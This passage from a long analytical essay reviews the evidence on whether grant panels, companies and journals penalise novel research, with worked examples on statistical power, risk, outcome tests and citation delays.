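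Boudreau and colleagues then adjusted the closest experts' scores for each reviewer's general generosity and distance. Among the better proposals, this moved the expert ranking further from the group's. They inferred that the experts were detecting subtle differences that the group missed. This supports the idea that close experts see more, but it does not show that anyone misread a novel proposal. A more direct test of misreading would have reviewers summarise each proposal and its author mark the summary for accuracy.

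Doubts about feasibility account for part of the penalty. In the working paper, when Boudreau and colleagues controlled for each reviewer's own feasibility score, the novelty coefficient shrank by 23%, from −2.21 to −1.70.

### How much the novelty estimate can support

Random assignment ensured that novel and conventional proposals had similar reviewers, but it could not make the proposals otherwise similar. Authors chose how novel to be, and those who chose unusual combinations may also have known less about diabetes or written less carefully. An entrant new to the field might propose a combination that specialists had already considered and dismissed without publishing anything about it. Blinding stops reviewers from holding an author's inexperience against a proposal, but it doesn't remove the weaknesses that inexperience causes in the proposal itself. The novelty estimate therefore depends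 on how well the features in X account for such differences.

Boudreau and colleagues argue that their analysis accounts well for hidden weaknesses in the proposals. If such weaknesses explained the novelty penalty, adding more features to the equation should have reduced it, but doing so generally made the penalty larger. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the analysis. The 2012 and 2016 coefficients are on different scales because one is based on a percentile, which runs from near 0 to 1, and the other on the share of unseen pairs, which only reaches 0.47.

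| Version | Novelty measure | Scores used | Held constant | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Percentile | Probably 2,130 | Nothing | −0.25 (0.20) |
| 2016 | Percentile | 689 | Reviewer, topic, author's record, format | −2.67 (0.64) |
| 2012 | Share of pairs | 2,130 | Reviewer, number of keywords | −2.21 (0.51) |
| 2012 | Share of pairs | 689 | Reviewer, number of keywords | −3.37 (0.92) |
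| 2012 | Share of pairs | 689 | The same, plus 27 measures of author's record | −2.97 (1.49) |

Someone who compared raw scores with novelty percentiles, as in the first row, would have seen almost no penalty. That row's standard error is too small to come from 689 scores, so the jump to −2.67 probably reflects a change of sample as well as the added features. Some of the growth in the penalty has a harmless explanation. In the working paper, novel proposals tended to have more keywords, and proposals with more keywords scored higher, so adjusting for the number of keywords alone moved the estimate from −1.53 to −2.38.

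The small number of proposals is a more serious problem. With 14.2 reviewers per proposal, 689 scores cover only about 49 proposals (689/14.2). The university's own members submitted 72, which should have produced about 1,020 scores, and the researchers do not explain the difference in either version. If novelty was spread evenly, the most novel fifth of this sample would be about ten proposals.

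Forty-nine proposals are too few for many controls. Each reviewer read only one block, so comparing scores from the same reviewer means comparing proposals within a block. If all ten blocks contained in-house proposals, there are 49 − 10 = 39 independent comparisons, so the equation can estimate at most 39 coefficients for features of proposals. Novelty and the features of the author and format take up eight. In the working paper, the researchers used indicators for 75 individual keywords, which was feasible with 150 proposals. They don't say how many they used in 2016, but with 75 the software would have had to drop many, and the novelty estimate could depend on which ones it dropped.

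The amount of variation the controls explained is little evidence that they measured quality, although it reassured the researchers. In the working paper, novelty and the 27 measures of the author's record explained 71% of the differences in score that any features of the proposals could have explained. Including the number of keywords, the model had 29 such variables, and 29 columns of random numbers would explain 29/39 of those differences on average, or about 74%.

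Some other coefficients in the published analysis also look implausible. An introduction raises the score by 1.85 points, each figure lowers it by 1.12, and each of the author's earlier publications lowers it by 0.15. At that rate, an author with 24 more publications (one standard deviation) would score 3.6 points lower, although citations would offset much of the difference. Such results are common when a model has too many overlapping variables for its data.

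The standard errors may also be too small. All the scores for a proposal share the same novelty, so 14 scores of one proposal say less about novelty than single scores of 14 proposals would. Boudreau and colleagues describe their standard errors as robust to some irregularities, but do not mention grouping the scores by proposal. If that grouping was ignored, a common correction is:

corrected error = reported error × √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

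m is the number of reviewers per proposal, and ρ is the correlation that remains between their scores for the same proposal after the controls. The standard error rises from 0.64 to 0.97 if ρ is 0.1, and to 1.22 if ρ is 0.2. With ρ at 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the penalty would run from about 0.3 to 5.1 points, so there would probably still be a penalty, but its size would be very uncertain.

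The working paper's estimate from all 150 proposals is better evidence that a penalty exists, because it uses three times as many proposals and barely changed when the 75 keyword indicators were added. However, it does not account for applicants' track records, which is a weakness in a contest open to complete newcomers.

A funder repeating the experiment should collect the same background data on every applicant and recruit more proposals, even if each gets fewer reviewers. If ρ is 0.2, spreading 2,130 scores over 426 proposals with 5 reviewers each would make the standard error for novelty about 30% smaller than with 150 proposals and 14 reviewers each. It would also allow many more control variables. Giving each reviewer a separate random selection of proposals, instead of a fixed block, would allow comparisons across the whole set.

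Even a precise estimate would not show that the reviewers were wrong, because Boudreau and colleagues had no data on how the projects turned out. They concede that very novel proposals may be worth less on average. If reviewers followed the fuller wording of the question and assumed success, the penalty would be accurate only if the most novel ideas matter less even when they work. If reviewers let the chance of failure affect their scores, as the feasibility result suggests some did, the penalty combines doubts about an idea's importance with doubts about whether anyone could carry it out.

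## Comparing results from contests, companies, funders and journals

The medical school contest was a single competition, so its novelty penalty might not appear elsewhere. Other researchers have looked for a similar penalty at companies, funders and journals. Companies and funders mostly gave less support to the most novel proposals, or to the people likely to write them. Journals gave more support to novel work, and so did NIH when deciding whether to renew grants.

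### Companies choosing among ideas

*Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) uses records of all 556 research proposals that employees of an international engineering consultancy submitted between 2006 and 2008. Panels of senior staff could fund a proposal in part, so the researchers measured its success by the share of the requested money it received. The panels funded 43% of the proposals in full and gave 22% nothing.

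The researchers used the medical school contest's measure of new keyword pairs, but searched for earlier uses of each pair in employees' descriptions of their own skills instead of in published work. A proposal could therefore count as novel even if the firm's competitors had used the idea for years.

With other measured features held constant, the awards followed a curve:

share funded = 2.21 × novelty − 4.31 × novelty² + other terms

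The fitted curve peaks at a novelty of 2.21/(2 × 4.31) = 0.256, and 39% of the proposals were more novel than that. The curve has the same hump shape as in the medical school contest, but the drop after the peak was modest for most proposals. According to the equation, a proposal at the 90th percentile of novelty (0.38) would get 7 percentage points less of its request than one at the peak (4.31 × (0.38 − 0.256)² = 0.07). The real difference would be smaller, because the equation describes an underlying preference that can go below 0% or above 100%, but awards can't.

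The position of the peak is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.133 to 0.372, or from just below the 25th percentile of novelty to almost the 90th. The results are good evidence that the firm's panels gave less to very novel proposals, but they don't show at what level of novelty the decline began.

The curve also depended on the panel. When a panel had more to read at a meeting, its awards peaked at a lower level of novelty and fell more steeply beyond that level. In the one panel whose running order the researchers knew, novel proposals did worse the later they came up. Panels with more varied expertise tolerated more novelty. The researchers found no advantage for novel proposals when the applicant worked in the same office as a panel member, though they had expected one. They did not assign panels at random, so other differences between meetings could explain some of these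 patterns. The firm also kept little information about what rejected projects might have achieved.

*Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?* (Krieger and Nanda, 2021) studied a drug company's contest for breakthrough ideas. Employees watched the 12 finalists pitch in three sessions of four and scored each project from 1 to 5 on five attributes. At the end of each session, they divided an imaginary $100 among its four projects. The company had told them how much each attribute should count, and the allocation screen showed them their weighted scores.

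Suppose an employee scores two projects like this:

| Attribute | Weight | Bold project | Safe project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformational potential | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Feasibility | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Team | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth of use | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Time to a first prototype | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Weighted average | | 3.67 | 3.67 |

The two projects are equally good under the company's formula, so they should get the same amount. But Krieger and Nanda found that employees gave less to projects that scored higher on potential than on timescale. Their estimate implies that the bold project would get about $9.50 less than the safe one. The average allocation was $25.

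The employees probably didn't misread these projects, since they had just given them high marks for potential. They seem to have cared more about execution than the company wanted them to, as Krieger, Nanda and colleagues (2022) put it in a later version of the study, *Scoring and Funding Breakthrough Ideas*. The evidence is limited because transformational potential is different from novelty, the money was imaginary, and only 61 of the 141 participants completed the allocation. The committee that spent the real money may have been bolder, since one of its four winners ranked ninth with the audience overall but third for transformational potential.

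Companies also ask outsiders for ideas. Piezunka and Dahlander (2015), in *Distant search, narrow attention*, examined how 922 organisations handled 105,127 suggestions submitted online. They measured each suggestion's distance from what the organisation knew by its content, its structural position and the person who made it. Organisations were less likely to pay attention to suggestions that were distant in any of these ways, and the effect grew as they received more suggestions.

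In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares this to returning from holiday to a full inbox and answering the easiest emails first. Many organisations also feel pressure to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions, which favours those that are easy to carry out. The result is consistent with the effect of workload at the engineering firm. But a suggestion that nobody follows up may not have received a bad review.

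### Funders and the records of their applicants

Much of the evidence on funders comes from applicants' earlier papers. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews several such studies. Ayoubi and colleagues (2021) found that scientists inclined towards novel work were more likely to apply to a Swiss programme for collaborative, interdisciplinary and breakthrough research, but less likely to win funding. Ke and colleagues add that these scientists also received lower ratings. Lanoë (2019) found that researchers in France with a record of novel work applied more often to programmes for new areas, but were no more likely to get funding.

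Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) studied the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up to fund ambitious research. Applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to succeed, even among the most cited researchers. The penalty was larger for people early in their careers, but those at top institutions did not face it. Ke and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Japan, where competitive grants produced more novel work than internal funding did, but only among high-status scientists.

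These results may reflect how panels judge people more than how they judge ideas. A researcher whose past work is very novel can submit a cautious proposal, perhaps because they expect an ambitious one to fail. Panels can also see where applicants have published, and Franzoni and Veugelers note that novel papers tend to appear in journals with lower impact factors. A panel that relies on journal prestige could therefore penalise novel researchers without considering whether their proposals are novel.

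Feliciani and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by measuring the proposals themselves in a study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder. The foundation's reviewers score proposals separately before a panel meets to recommend winners. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the study found that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores over a ten-year period. But after the panel meetings, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same call. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals overall, so this cut a novel proposal's chances by about 7% to 9%.

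The foundation's novelty penalty did not appear in its review scores, whereas individual scores in the medical school contest already showed one. A funder therefore needs to test its final decisions as well as its reviews.

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) looked instead at the age of the ideas behind funded work. Franzoni and Veugelers report that this study found NIH was most likely to support ideas 7 to 10 years old. This is another hump-shaped pattern, with less support for both newer and older ideas, although age is only one aspect of novelty.

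The evidence does not consistently show a penalty for novelty in particular, although Franzoni and Veugelers conclude that it consistently shows a disadvantage for research with the features of breakthroughs. The French study found no difference in success, the individual scores at Novo Nordisk showed no penalty, and NIH favoured novelty in its renewal decisions.

### Grant renewals and four measures of risk

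When an NIH grant ends, its holder can compete for another period of funding. Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 grant periods from 1980 to 2015, of which NIH renewed 45%. They measured risk in four ways from the papers that each grant had produced:

- Extreme outcomes are the gap between the grant's most and least cited papers, in percentiles for their year of publication.
- Disruption is high if later papers cite one of the grant's papers but ignore the earlier work it cites.
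- Pivoting is the share of keyword pairs that are new to the researcher compared with the previous five years.
- Standing out is the share of keyword pairs that nobody else funded through the same institute and review panel that year had used in their grant abstracts.

Riskier grants did worse on all four measures. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the renewal rates of the lowest and highest tenths of the scale each differed from that of the grants in between.

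| Measure of risk | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

These gaps range from 9.5% (standing out) to 24.4% (disruption) of the renewal rate in the middle. Most of each gap comes from the high renewal rate of the safest grants, so the gaps overstate any penalty on the riskiest ones. The most disruptive grants were renewed more often than those just below them in disruption.

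The link with novelty was about as strong but in the opposite direction. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the previous three years. The result held when they counted only pairs from the previous year, so a preference for recently fashionable topics is unlikely to explain all of it.

However, the penalties for pivoting and standing out were larger among more novel grants. The other two risk measures showed no clear difference. Azoulay and Greenblatt write in the revised abstract that the risk penalty "tends to be sharper for more novel research".

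The main difficulty is that these measures describe results, while risk is a feature of a project before its results are known. The revised abstract defines risk as choosing, in advance, work whose possible outcomes are wider or less well understood than those of the alternatives. But a researcher could choose a risky project and get an ordinary result. Another could produce one weak paper through carelessness and appear to have taken a risk, though reviewers who declined to renew that researcher's grant would not be punishing risk.

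The data also omit grants that produced no papers, and they don't distinguish researchers who failed to win a renewal from those who never applied. Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for many characteristics of the researchers and their institutions, but they describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

### Journals

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) covers 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. The researchers measured a manuscript's novelty by how atypical the pairs of journals in its reference list were. The journals accepted novel manuscripts more often, and the acceptance rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Editors also favoured the more novel manuscripts among those with similar reviewer recommendations.

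This can be true even though Wang and colleagues found that novel papers appear in less prestigious journals. Researchers may send unusual papers to less prestigious or specialist journals, so that each journal prefers novel submissions while the most prestigious ones receive fewer of them. The measures also differ, because Wang and colleagues counted only first-time journal pairs. A journal might welcome moderately unusual combinations and still resist the few most unusual papers.

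The table compares the main studies.

| Study | What people judged | Where novelty was measured | Result for novel work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criscuolo and colleagues | Proposals in one firm | Proposal, against staff skills | Best at a moderate level | One firm, no outcomes |
| Krieger and Nanda | Pitches in one firm | Reviewers' scores for potential | Penalty if execution looked weak | 12 projects, imaginary money |
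| Piezunka and Dahlander | Outsiders' suggestions | Distance from the organisation | Less attention | Attention is not a score |
| Ayoubi and colleagues | Swiss grant proposals | Applicant's record | Penalty | Proposals may differ from records |
| Veugelers and colleagues | ERC grant proposals | Applicant's record | Penalty, mainly early in careers | Proposals may differ from records |
| Feliciani and colleagues | Private grant proposals | Proposal | Penalty only after panels met | One funder |
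| Azoulay and Greenblatt | NIH renewals | Papers from the grant | Preference | Only grants already funded once |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Journal manuscripts | Reference list | Preference | Authors choose the journal |

The preferences come from the two studies in which reviewers could see results.

### Why results might change the verdict

Evaluators of finished work don't have to allow for the chance that it will fail. Suppose 30% of novel projects succeed and are worth 9 points when they do, while 60% of conventional projects succeed and are worth 5. Failures are worth nothing and are never submitted to a journal. An accurate grant panel would value the novel proposals at 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and the conventional ones at 0.6 × 5 = 3.0. An accurate journal would value the resulting papers at 9 and 5. The panel's scores would show a novelty penalty and the journal's a novelty preference, even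 though both were accurate.

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, offer a different explanation, which applies even if every experiment gives a clear answer. They assume that scientists value an experiment for how much it changes beliefs. Its expected value is then:

value = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the change in beliefs it causes)

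This formula gives different answers depending on whose probabilities and whose beliefs go into it. A researcher who hopes to publish uses their own probabilities but wants to change their peers' beliefs. Grant reviewers judge the project using their own probabilities. If a researcher has good reason to expect a result that others think unlikely, the reviewers will give little weight to the outcome that makes the project attractive.

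Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In their example, 70% of scientists are almost certain that there isn't, and 30% are almost certain that there is. Learning the answer is worth 1 to each scientist who turns out to be wrong and 0 to the rest. A researcher who believes in Martian life expects to change the minds of 70% of the field, so the experiment is worth 0.7 to them as a publication, compared with 0.3 to a sceptic.

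Reviewers who care only about what they will learn themselves value a proposal at 0, because each is sure they already know the answer. If they care about what the whole field will learn, 70% of them expect to convert the other 30%, and 30% expect to convert the other 70%. Their average valuation is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Panels can therefore reach different decisions depending on whether they consider what each reviewer would learn or what the field would learn.

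The conflict is greater when fewer people share the researcher's belief. If 5% of the field believed in Martian life, a believer would value the experiment at 0.95, but reviewers considering the whole field would value it at 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095.

Most scientists are less certain than this, so the full model treats beliefs as probabilities and measures how much seeing the result improves an observer's predictions. One common measure values a definite answer at log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the observer gave that answer beforehand. An answer they thought 90% likely is worth 0.15, and one they thought 10% likely is worth 3.32.

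A safe experiment that everyone agrees is equally likely to go either way is worth log₂(1/0.5) = 1 whatever happens. A bold experiment tests an idea that the field thinks is 10% likely to be right, but the researcher thinks is 60% likely because of something they have noticed.

| Who is valuing it | Safe experiment | Bold experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher hoping to publish | 1 | 0.6 × 3.32 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 2.05 |
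| Grant reviewers | 1 | 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 |

The researcher prefers the bold experiment, but the reviewers prefer the safe one. The bold experiment is riskier because it will be worth either 3.32 or 0.15 to the field. If the idea proves right, the reviewers who would have rejected the proposal will value the paper at more than three times the safe result.

The reviewers aren't necessarily wrong to turn it down. They don't know what the researcher has noticed, and an overconfident researcher would make the same claims. The researcher could raise the reviewers' own probability above 10% by explaining the evidence, but this is hard to do in a short application or before collecting preliminary data.

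Gross and Bergstrom's model fits the broad difference between grants and journals, but it does not directly predict how either will treat work that these studies measure as novel. The model is about surprising results, whereas the studies measure unusual combinations of keywords or references. A paper can contain an unusual combination and still confirm what everyone believed. Gross and Bergstrom also assume that reviewers reason correctly from their beliefs, so their model leaves out fatigue, rivalry and misreading.

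Renewals fall between the two stages, because an NIH panel decides on future work but can see what the last grant produced. If reviewers mark down novel proposals mainly because they doubt the work will succeed, a successful first grant should reassure them. A funder could test this by comparing how its reviewers treat equally novel first applications and renewals.

### Differences in who applies and who decides

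In all of these studies, people chose what to submit. As in the medical school contest, weak proposals from newcomers could look like evidence of a penalty. But if researchers propose only their most promising novel ideas, novel proposals will be better than average, which could hide a penalty.

A selection process can also change its own pool of applicants. Early-career researchers whom the ERC rejected but who could still reapply became less likely to publish novel papers than those it funded. Franzoni and Veugelers report that Veugelers and colleagues saw this as preparation for a safer second application. ESMT Berlin's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* similarly reports that outsiders who felt their suggestions were unlikely to be chosen gradually stopped making them, and the remaining ideas became less diverse. A funder's novelty penalty could therefore shrink because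 the people it used to penalise had given up.

Selection is a particular problem for the renewal study because it covers only funded grants. If NIH demands more of novel applications the first time round, those that pass will be unusually strong and could do well at renewal even if reviewers still mark them down for novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that studying only funded grants probably makes them underestimate the penalty on risk. For the same reason, they may overestimate the preference for novelty.

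Decision rules also differ. A journal editor can accept an unusual paper despite lukewarm reviews, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found that editors did tend to favour novelty. When the panels at Novo Nordisk departed from the scores, they tended to favour less novel proposals. Discretion can therefore help or hurt novel work, depending on what the person using it is trying to achieve. An editor gains from publishing a paper that attracts attention and can see that the work succeeded, while a panel may have to defend a project that fails.

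If support rises and then falls with novelty, the slope of a fitted straight line also depends on which part of the curve a study's submissions cover. On the engineering firm's curve, proposals spread evenly between novelty values of 0.05 and 0.25 would give a slope of +0.92, which looks like a preference for novelty. Proposals spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.45 would give −0.81, which looks like a penalty, even if the same panel rated both sets.

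### Separating novelty from risk

Reviewers who dislike risk will appear to dislike novelty if novel proposals tend to be riskier. Suppose they give an extra 0.5 points for each unit of novelty but take off 1 point for each unit of risk, and that risk rises by 0.8 for each unit of novelty. A study that measures only novelty will find:

0.5 − (1 × 0.8) = −0.3

A study that does not separate novelty from risk could report a novelty penalty even among reviewers who like novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt included both in the same analysis to check for this. The two were only weakly correlated, and accounting for novelty barely changed the penalties on risk.

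The company studies suggest that the role of risk varies between companies. At the drug company, concern about execution explains why employees gave less to projects with high potential. At the engineering firm, the average project funded in 2008 received less than $25,000, and Criscuolo and colleagues say that financial risk was not directly related to novelty. The firm's panels still gave less to the most novel proposals, so fear of losing money is unlikely to be the only reason.

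A funder that wants to separate the two cannot use citations, because a new proposal has none. It could instead ask reviewers to estimate the chance that a project will succeed (p) and its value if it does (V). If failure is worth nothing, the expected value is pV and the standard deviation is V√(p(1 − p)). A project with a 50% chance of being worth 10 and one with a 10% chance of being worth 50 both have an expected value of 5, but their standard deviations are 5 and 15. If reviewers consistently score the second kind lower, they are penalising risk, whether or not the projects are novel. These estimates may contain the same misjudgements as the overall scores, so the funder would also need to check them against the results of the projects it funds.

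## Deciding whether a lower score is a mistake

Whether a novelty penalty is a mistake depends on what the projects would go on to achieve.

### Chance of success and size of payoff

Suppose a conventional project has an 80% chance of producing a result worth 4, and a novel project has an 8% chance of producing a result worth 50. Either is worth nothing if it fails. Their expected values are:

conventional: 0.8 × 4 = 3.2

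novel: 0.08 × 50 = 4.0

A reviewer who scores mainly the chance of success will mistakenly prefer the conventional project. But if the novel result would be worth only 30, the novel project's expected value is 0.08 × 30 = 2.4, and the same preference is right. The reviewer's scores would be the same in both cases.

The answer can also depend on small differences in probability. With a payoff of 50, the novel project is the better choice if its chance of success is above 6.4% (3.2/50), but few reviewers could tell a 6% chance from an 8% one.

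Reviewers at NIH may give too much weight to the chance of success. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, cite a 2010 analysis by the agency which suggested that the score for a project's approach, where feasibility counts most, weighed heavily in the overall score. They also recall a saying about proposals to determine protein structures, "No crystal, no grant". Applicants apparently had to grow the protein crystals, a difficult step, before they could get funding. They argue that when reviewers give a single score, doubts about feasibility can lead them to ignore a small chance of major success.

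Reviewers may also overlook findings outside a project's main aim, which NIH does not ask them to weigh. If the novel project with a payoff of 30 also has a 10% chance of a side finding worth 10, its expected value rises from 2.4 to 3.4 and it becomes the better choice. Azoulay and Greenblatt also note that failed experiments often make later research more productive, although the scientists who ran them may benefit little.

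### When a funder should accept more spread

A project with an 8% chance of success will probably fail, and the person who recommended it may look foolish. *The Risk of Caution* (Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on choosing research projects. Most participants picked lower-risk projects over ones more likely to produce a large payoff, even though the incentives favoured the latter. Those more tolerant of risk in their own lives were more likely to fund potential breakthroughs. An organisation's choices may therefore reflect the personal risk tolerance of whoever makes them.

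Any one failure matters less to a funder with many projects. If it backs 100 novel projects like the one worth 50, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 4,000. Their expected total is 400, compared with 320 for 100 conventional projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt use this argument to explain why funders can bear more risk than individual scientists. But the 100 novel projects would still have about a 30% chance of producing less in total than the conventional ones.

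When only the best result matters, the funder should value spread rather than merely tolerate it. Suppose a funder backs ten rival approaches to the same treatment and will use whichever works best. Ten conventional projects will almost certainly give it a result worth 4. Ten novel projects, each with an 8% chance of a payoff of 30, have a 57% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.92¹⁰), so the best result is worth about 17 on average. The funder should choose the novel projects even though each has a lower expected value than a conventional one.

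If the ten projects concern ten different diseases, the value of a set is the sum of its results. The novel set is then worth 24 and the conventional set 32, and the funder gains nothing from the extra spread.

Having many projects also doesn't help if they are likely to fail together. If 100 novel projects all depend on the same untested technique, there could be a 92% chance that every one of them fails. A small charity that makes three awards a year has a similar problem, because three independent novel projects have a 78% chance of producing nothing.

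### Comparing projects near the cutoff

The economist Gary Becker proposed a way to detect unfair lending that funders can adapt. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender may be approving only exceptionally safe minority applicants, according to *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016). This is called an outcome test because it uses what happened after the decision. Researchers had applied it to scientific publication by 1996, according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018).

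For grants, the test compares projects that only just won funding. If reviewers underrate novel proposals, the novel projects in this group should later do better than the conventional ones. Suppose the cutoff is a score of 6 and reviewers underrate novel proposals by 0.7 points. Leaving random errors aside, a novel proposal that scores 6 deserves 6.7, while a conventional one deserves its 6. The difference in their later results is an estimate of the bias.

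Comparing the averages of all funded projects instead can give the wrong answer. The table shows two imaginary funders, each with equal numbers of projects at the values listed.

| | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of conventional projects funded | 3 and 4 | 3 and 7 |
| Value of novel projects funded | 3 and 10 | 4 and 5 |
| Average, conventional | 3.5 | 5 |
| Average, novel | 6.5 | 4.5 |
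| Lowest value funded, conventional | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest value funded, novel | 3 | 4 |

Funder A has the same bar for both kinds of project, but the averages make it look biased against novelty because it happens to have some outstanding novel projects. Funder B demands more of novel proposals, yet the averages make it look biased in their favour. Simoiu and colleagues call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the averages include projects far from the margin where decisions are close. They found that it could produce misleading results in real data on 4.5 million police traffic stops.

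Researchers who study police searches have to estimate how suspicious each driver seemed. A funder has an easier task because it has recorded the scores and can pick out the projects near the cutoff. But this works only if scores decide most awards. If staff choose freely among the proposals, a novel project with a middling score may have won because someone saw unusual promise in it, and its success would be weak evidence about the reviewers.

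Azoulay and Greenblatt applied Becker's reasoning to renewed grants and found that patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often. But they compared all renewed grants, so the difference could have arisen even if riskier grants didn't face a higher bar.

A proper test needs many projects. Suppose 10% of conventional projects near the cutoff lead to a highly cited paper, and 15% of novel ones do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a funder would need about 680 projects of each kind. Most funders would have to pool many years of results or combine their data with others'.

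### Rejected proposals

Another difficulty is that nobody can observe what rejected proposals would have produced. Projects just above the cutoff are a reasonable guide to those just below it, but not to novel proposals that reviewers ranked near the bottom, where the most serious mistakes could be. Some rejected projects go ahead with other money, but these are probably cheaper or further advanced than the rest. A funder could get better evidence by funding a few rejected proposals chosen at random.

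The alternative is a statistical correction. Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019), in *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies*, used one to study 17,835 applications to the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Teams whose members had more varied expertise, education and ability were less likely to win funding. But among projects funded between 2005 and 2007, these teams were generally more likely to be in the top quarter for citations.

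To allow for the missing results of rejected applications, the researchers used quarterly changes in the council's overall acceptance rate. When the rate is high, an application is more likely to succeed for reasons unrelated to its quality. This helps a model separate what makes a project likely to win funding from what makes it likely to do well. The method depends on applicants not timing weak applications for quarters with high acceptance rates, which would be hard because they don't know the budget or the number of competitors.

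The study is about diverse teams, and the novelty of their projects could not be measured from its data. Its measure of success also favours teams with more variable results, which would reach the top quarter more often even if their average were the same as other teams'.

Banal-Estañol and colleagues define bias more strictly than a funder may want to. They count an agency as biased against a characteristic only if the characteristic makes a project more likely to succeed but less likely to win funding. The 0.7-point excess in the thyroid cancer example would not count as bias under their definition, because the novel projects were worth slightly less. A funder would still lose good projects by marking them down too far.

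### What novel work goes on to achieve

Evidence on inventions gives some support to sceptical reviewers. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, found that new components and combinations led to inventions that were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness.

For scientific papers, the spread is similar but the average is higher. Wang and colleagues tracked 15 years of citations to 661,643 papers published in 2001. They called a paper highly novel if its score for new journal pairs put it in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it had at least one new pair but scored lower. Compared with papers that had no new pairs but were similar in field, number of references and authorship, highly novel papers received 16% more citations on average. They had 18% higher odds of being among the most cited 10%, but also 15% higher odds of being among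 the least cited 10%. Moderately novel papers received only 3% more citations and were not more likely to be among the least cited 10%.

The difference was largest for the most successful papers. Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1%, or a chance of roughly 1.6% instead of 1%, so most of them did not reach it. Papers in the top 1% were also more likely to cite highly novel work than other work with the same number of citations, so part of the value of novel work may lie in what others build on it.

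Much of this recognition came from outside the papers' own fields. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being in the top 1% for citations from other fields. Within their own fields, they had no detectable advantage, and moderately novel papers did worse than conventional ones. A peer review panel drawn from a single discipline may therefore accurately predict how that discipline will receive a project and still miss most of its value.

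Novel papers also took time to be recognised. The table compares their odds of reaching the top 1% with those of papers without new pairs, by the number of years of citations Wang and colleagues counted.

| Years of citations counted | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −27% | −24% |
| 2 | −25% | −19% |
| 3 | −3% | −10% |
| 5 | +17% | −4% |
| 10 | +43% | +9% |
| 15 | +57% | +13% |

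The differences for highly novel papers at three years and moderately novel papers at five years could be due to chance. The 2004 paper on imaging brain tissue illustrates the delay, since it did not reach the top 1% in biology until 2012.

A short follow-up can therefore reverse the result of an outcome test. A funder that counted only two years of citations might find that novel projects near its cutoff did worse than conventional ones, and conclude that it had been too generous to the novel ones. After 15 years, the novel projects might be ahead, which would suggest that it had been too strict. The wait is even longer if it starts at the award, because a project can take years to produce its first paper. Journal prestige is also a poor early measure, because highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 17% lower than those of comparable papers. Even the ones in leading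 journals took longer to gain recognition.

Studies that begin with grants have less consistent results. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (Zhuang and Acuna, 2019) analysed about 920,000 papers from 170,000 NSF and NIH grants. It measured a grant's novelty by how unusual the topics in its summary were compared with grants from the previous two years. Papers from the most novel grant on this scale would receive about 47 more citations than papers from the least novel at NSF, and 17 more at NIH.

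These figures compare the two ends of the scale, so the difference between two typical grants would be much smaller. The NIH result also depended on how finely the researchers sorted the text. With 100 topics instead of 50, the difference fell to about 6 citations, which could be chance. They had at most nine years of citations, which may understate the eventual benefit of novelty. But all the grants had passed review, so the novel ones may have been unusually strong, as in the study of NIH renewals.

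In education research, novelty may bring little benefit. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* covers 8,715 NSF awards and compares researchers who had received one with researchers who would receive one later. Proposal novelty was only weakly and inconsistently linked to the number of papers, their citations and the standing of the journals. Citations may be a poor measure, since a project that improves teaching can succeed without attracting many.

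The kind of novelty may matter too. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found that papers introducing new topics to a field had no detectable citation advantage over five years, although two other kinds of novelty were associated with more citations. Five years may be too short to judge new topics, given the delays that Wang and colleagues found.

### Could the penalty be right?

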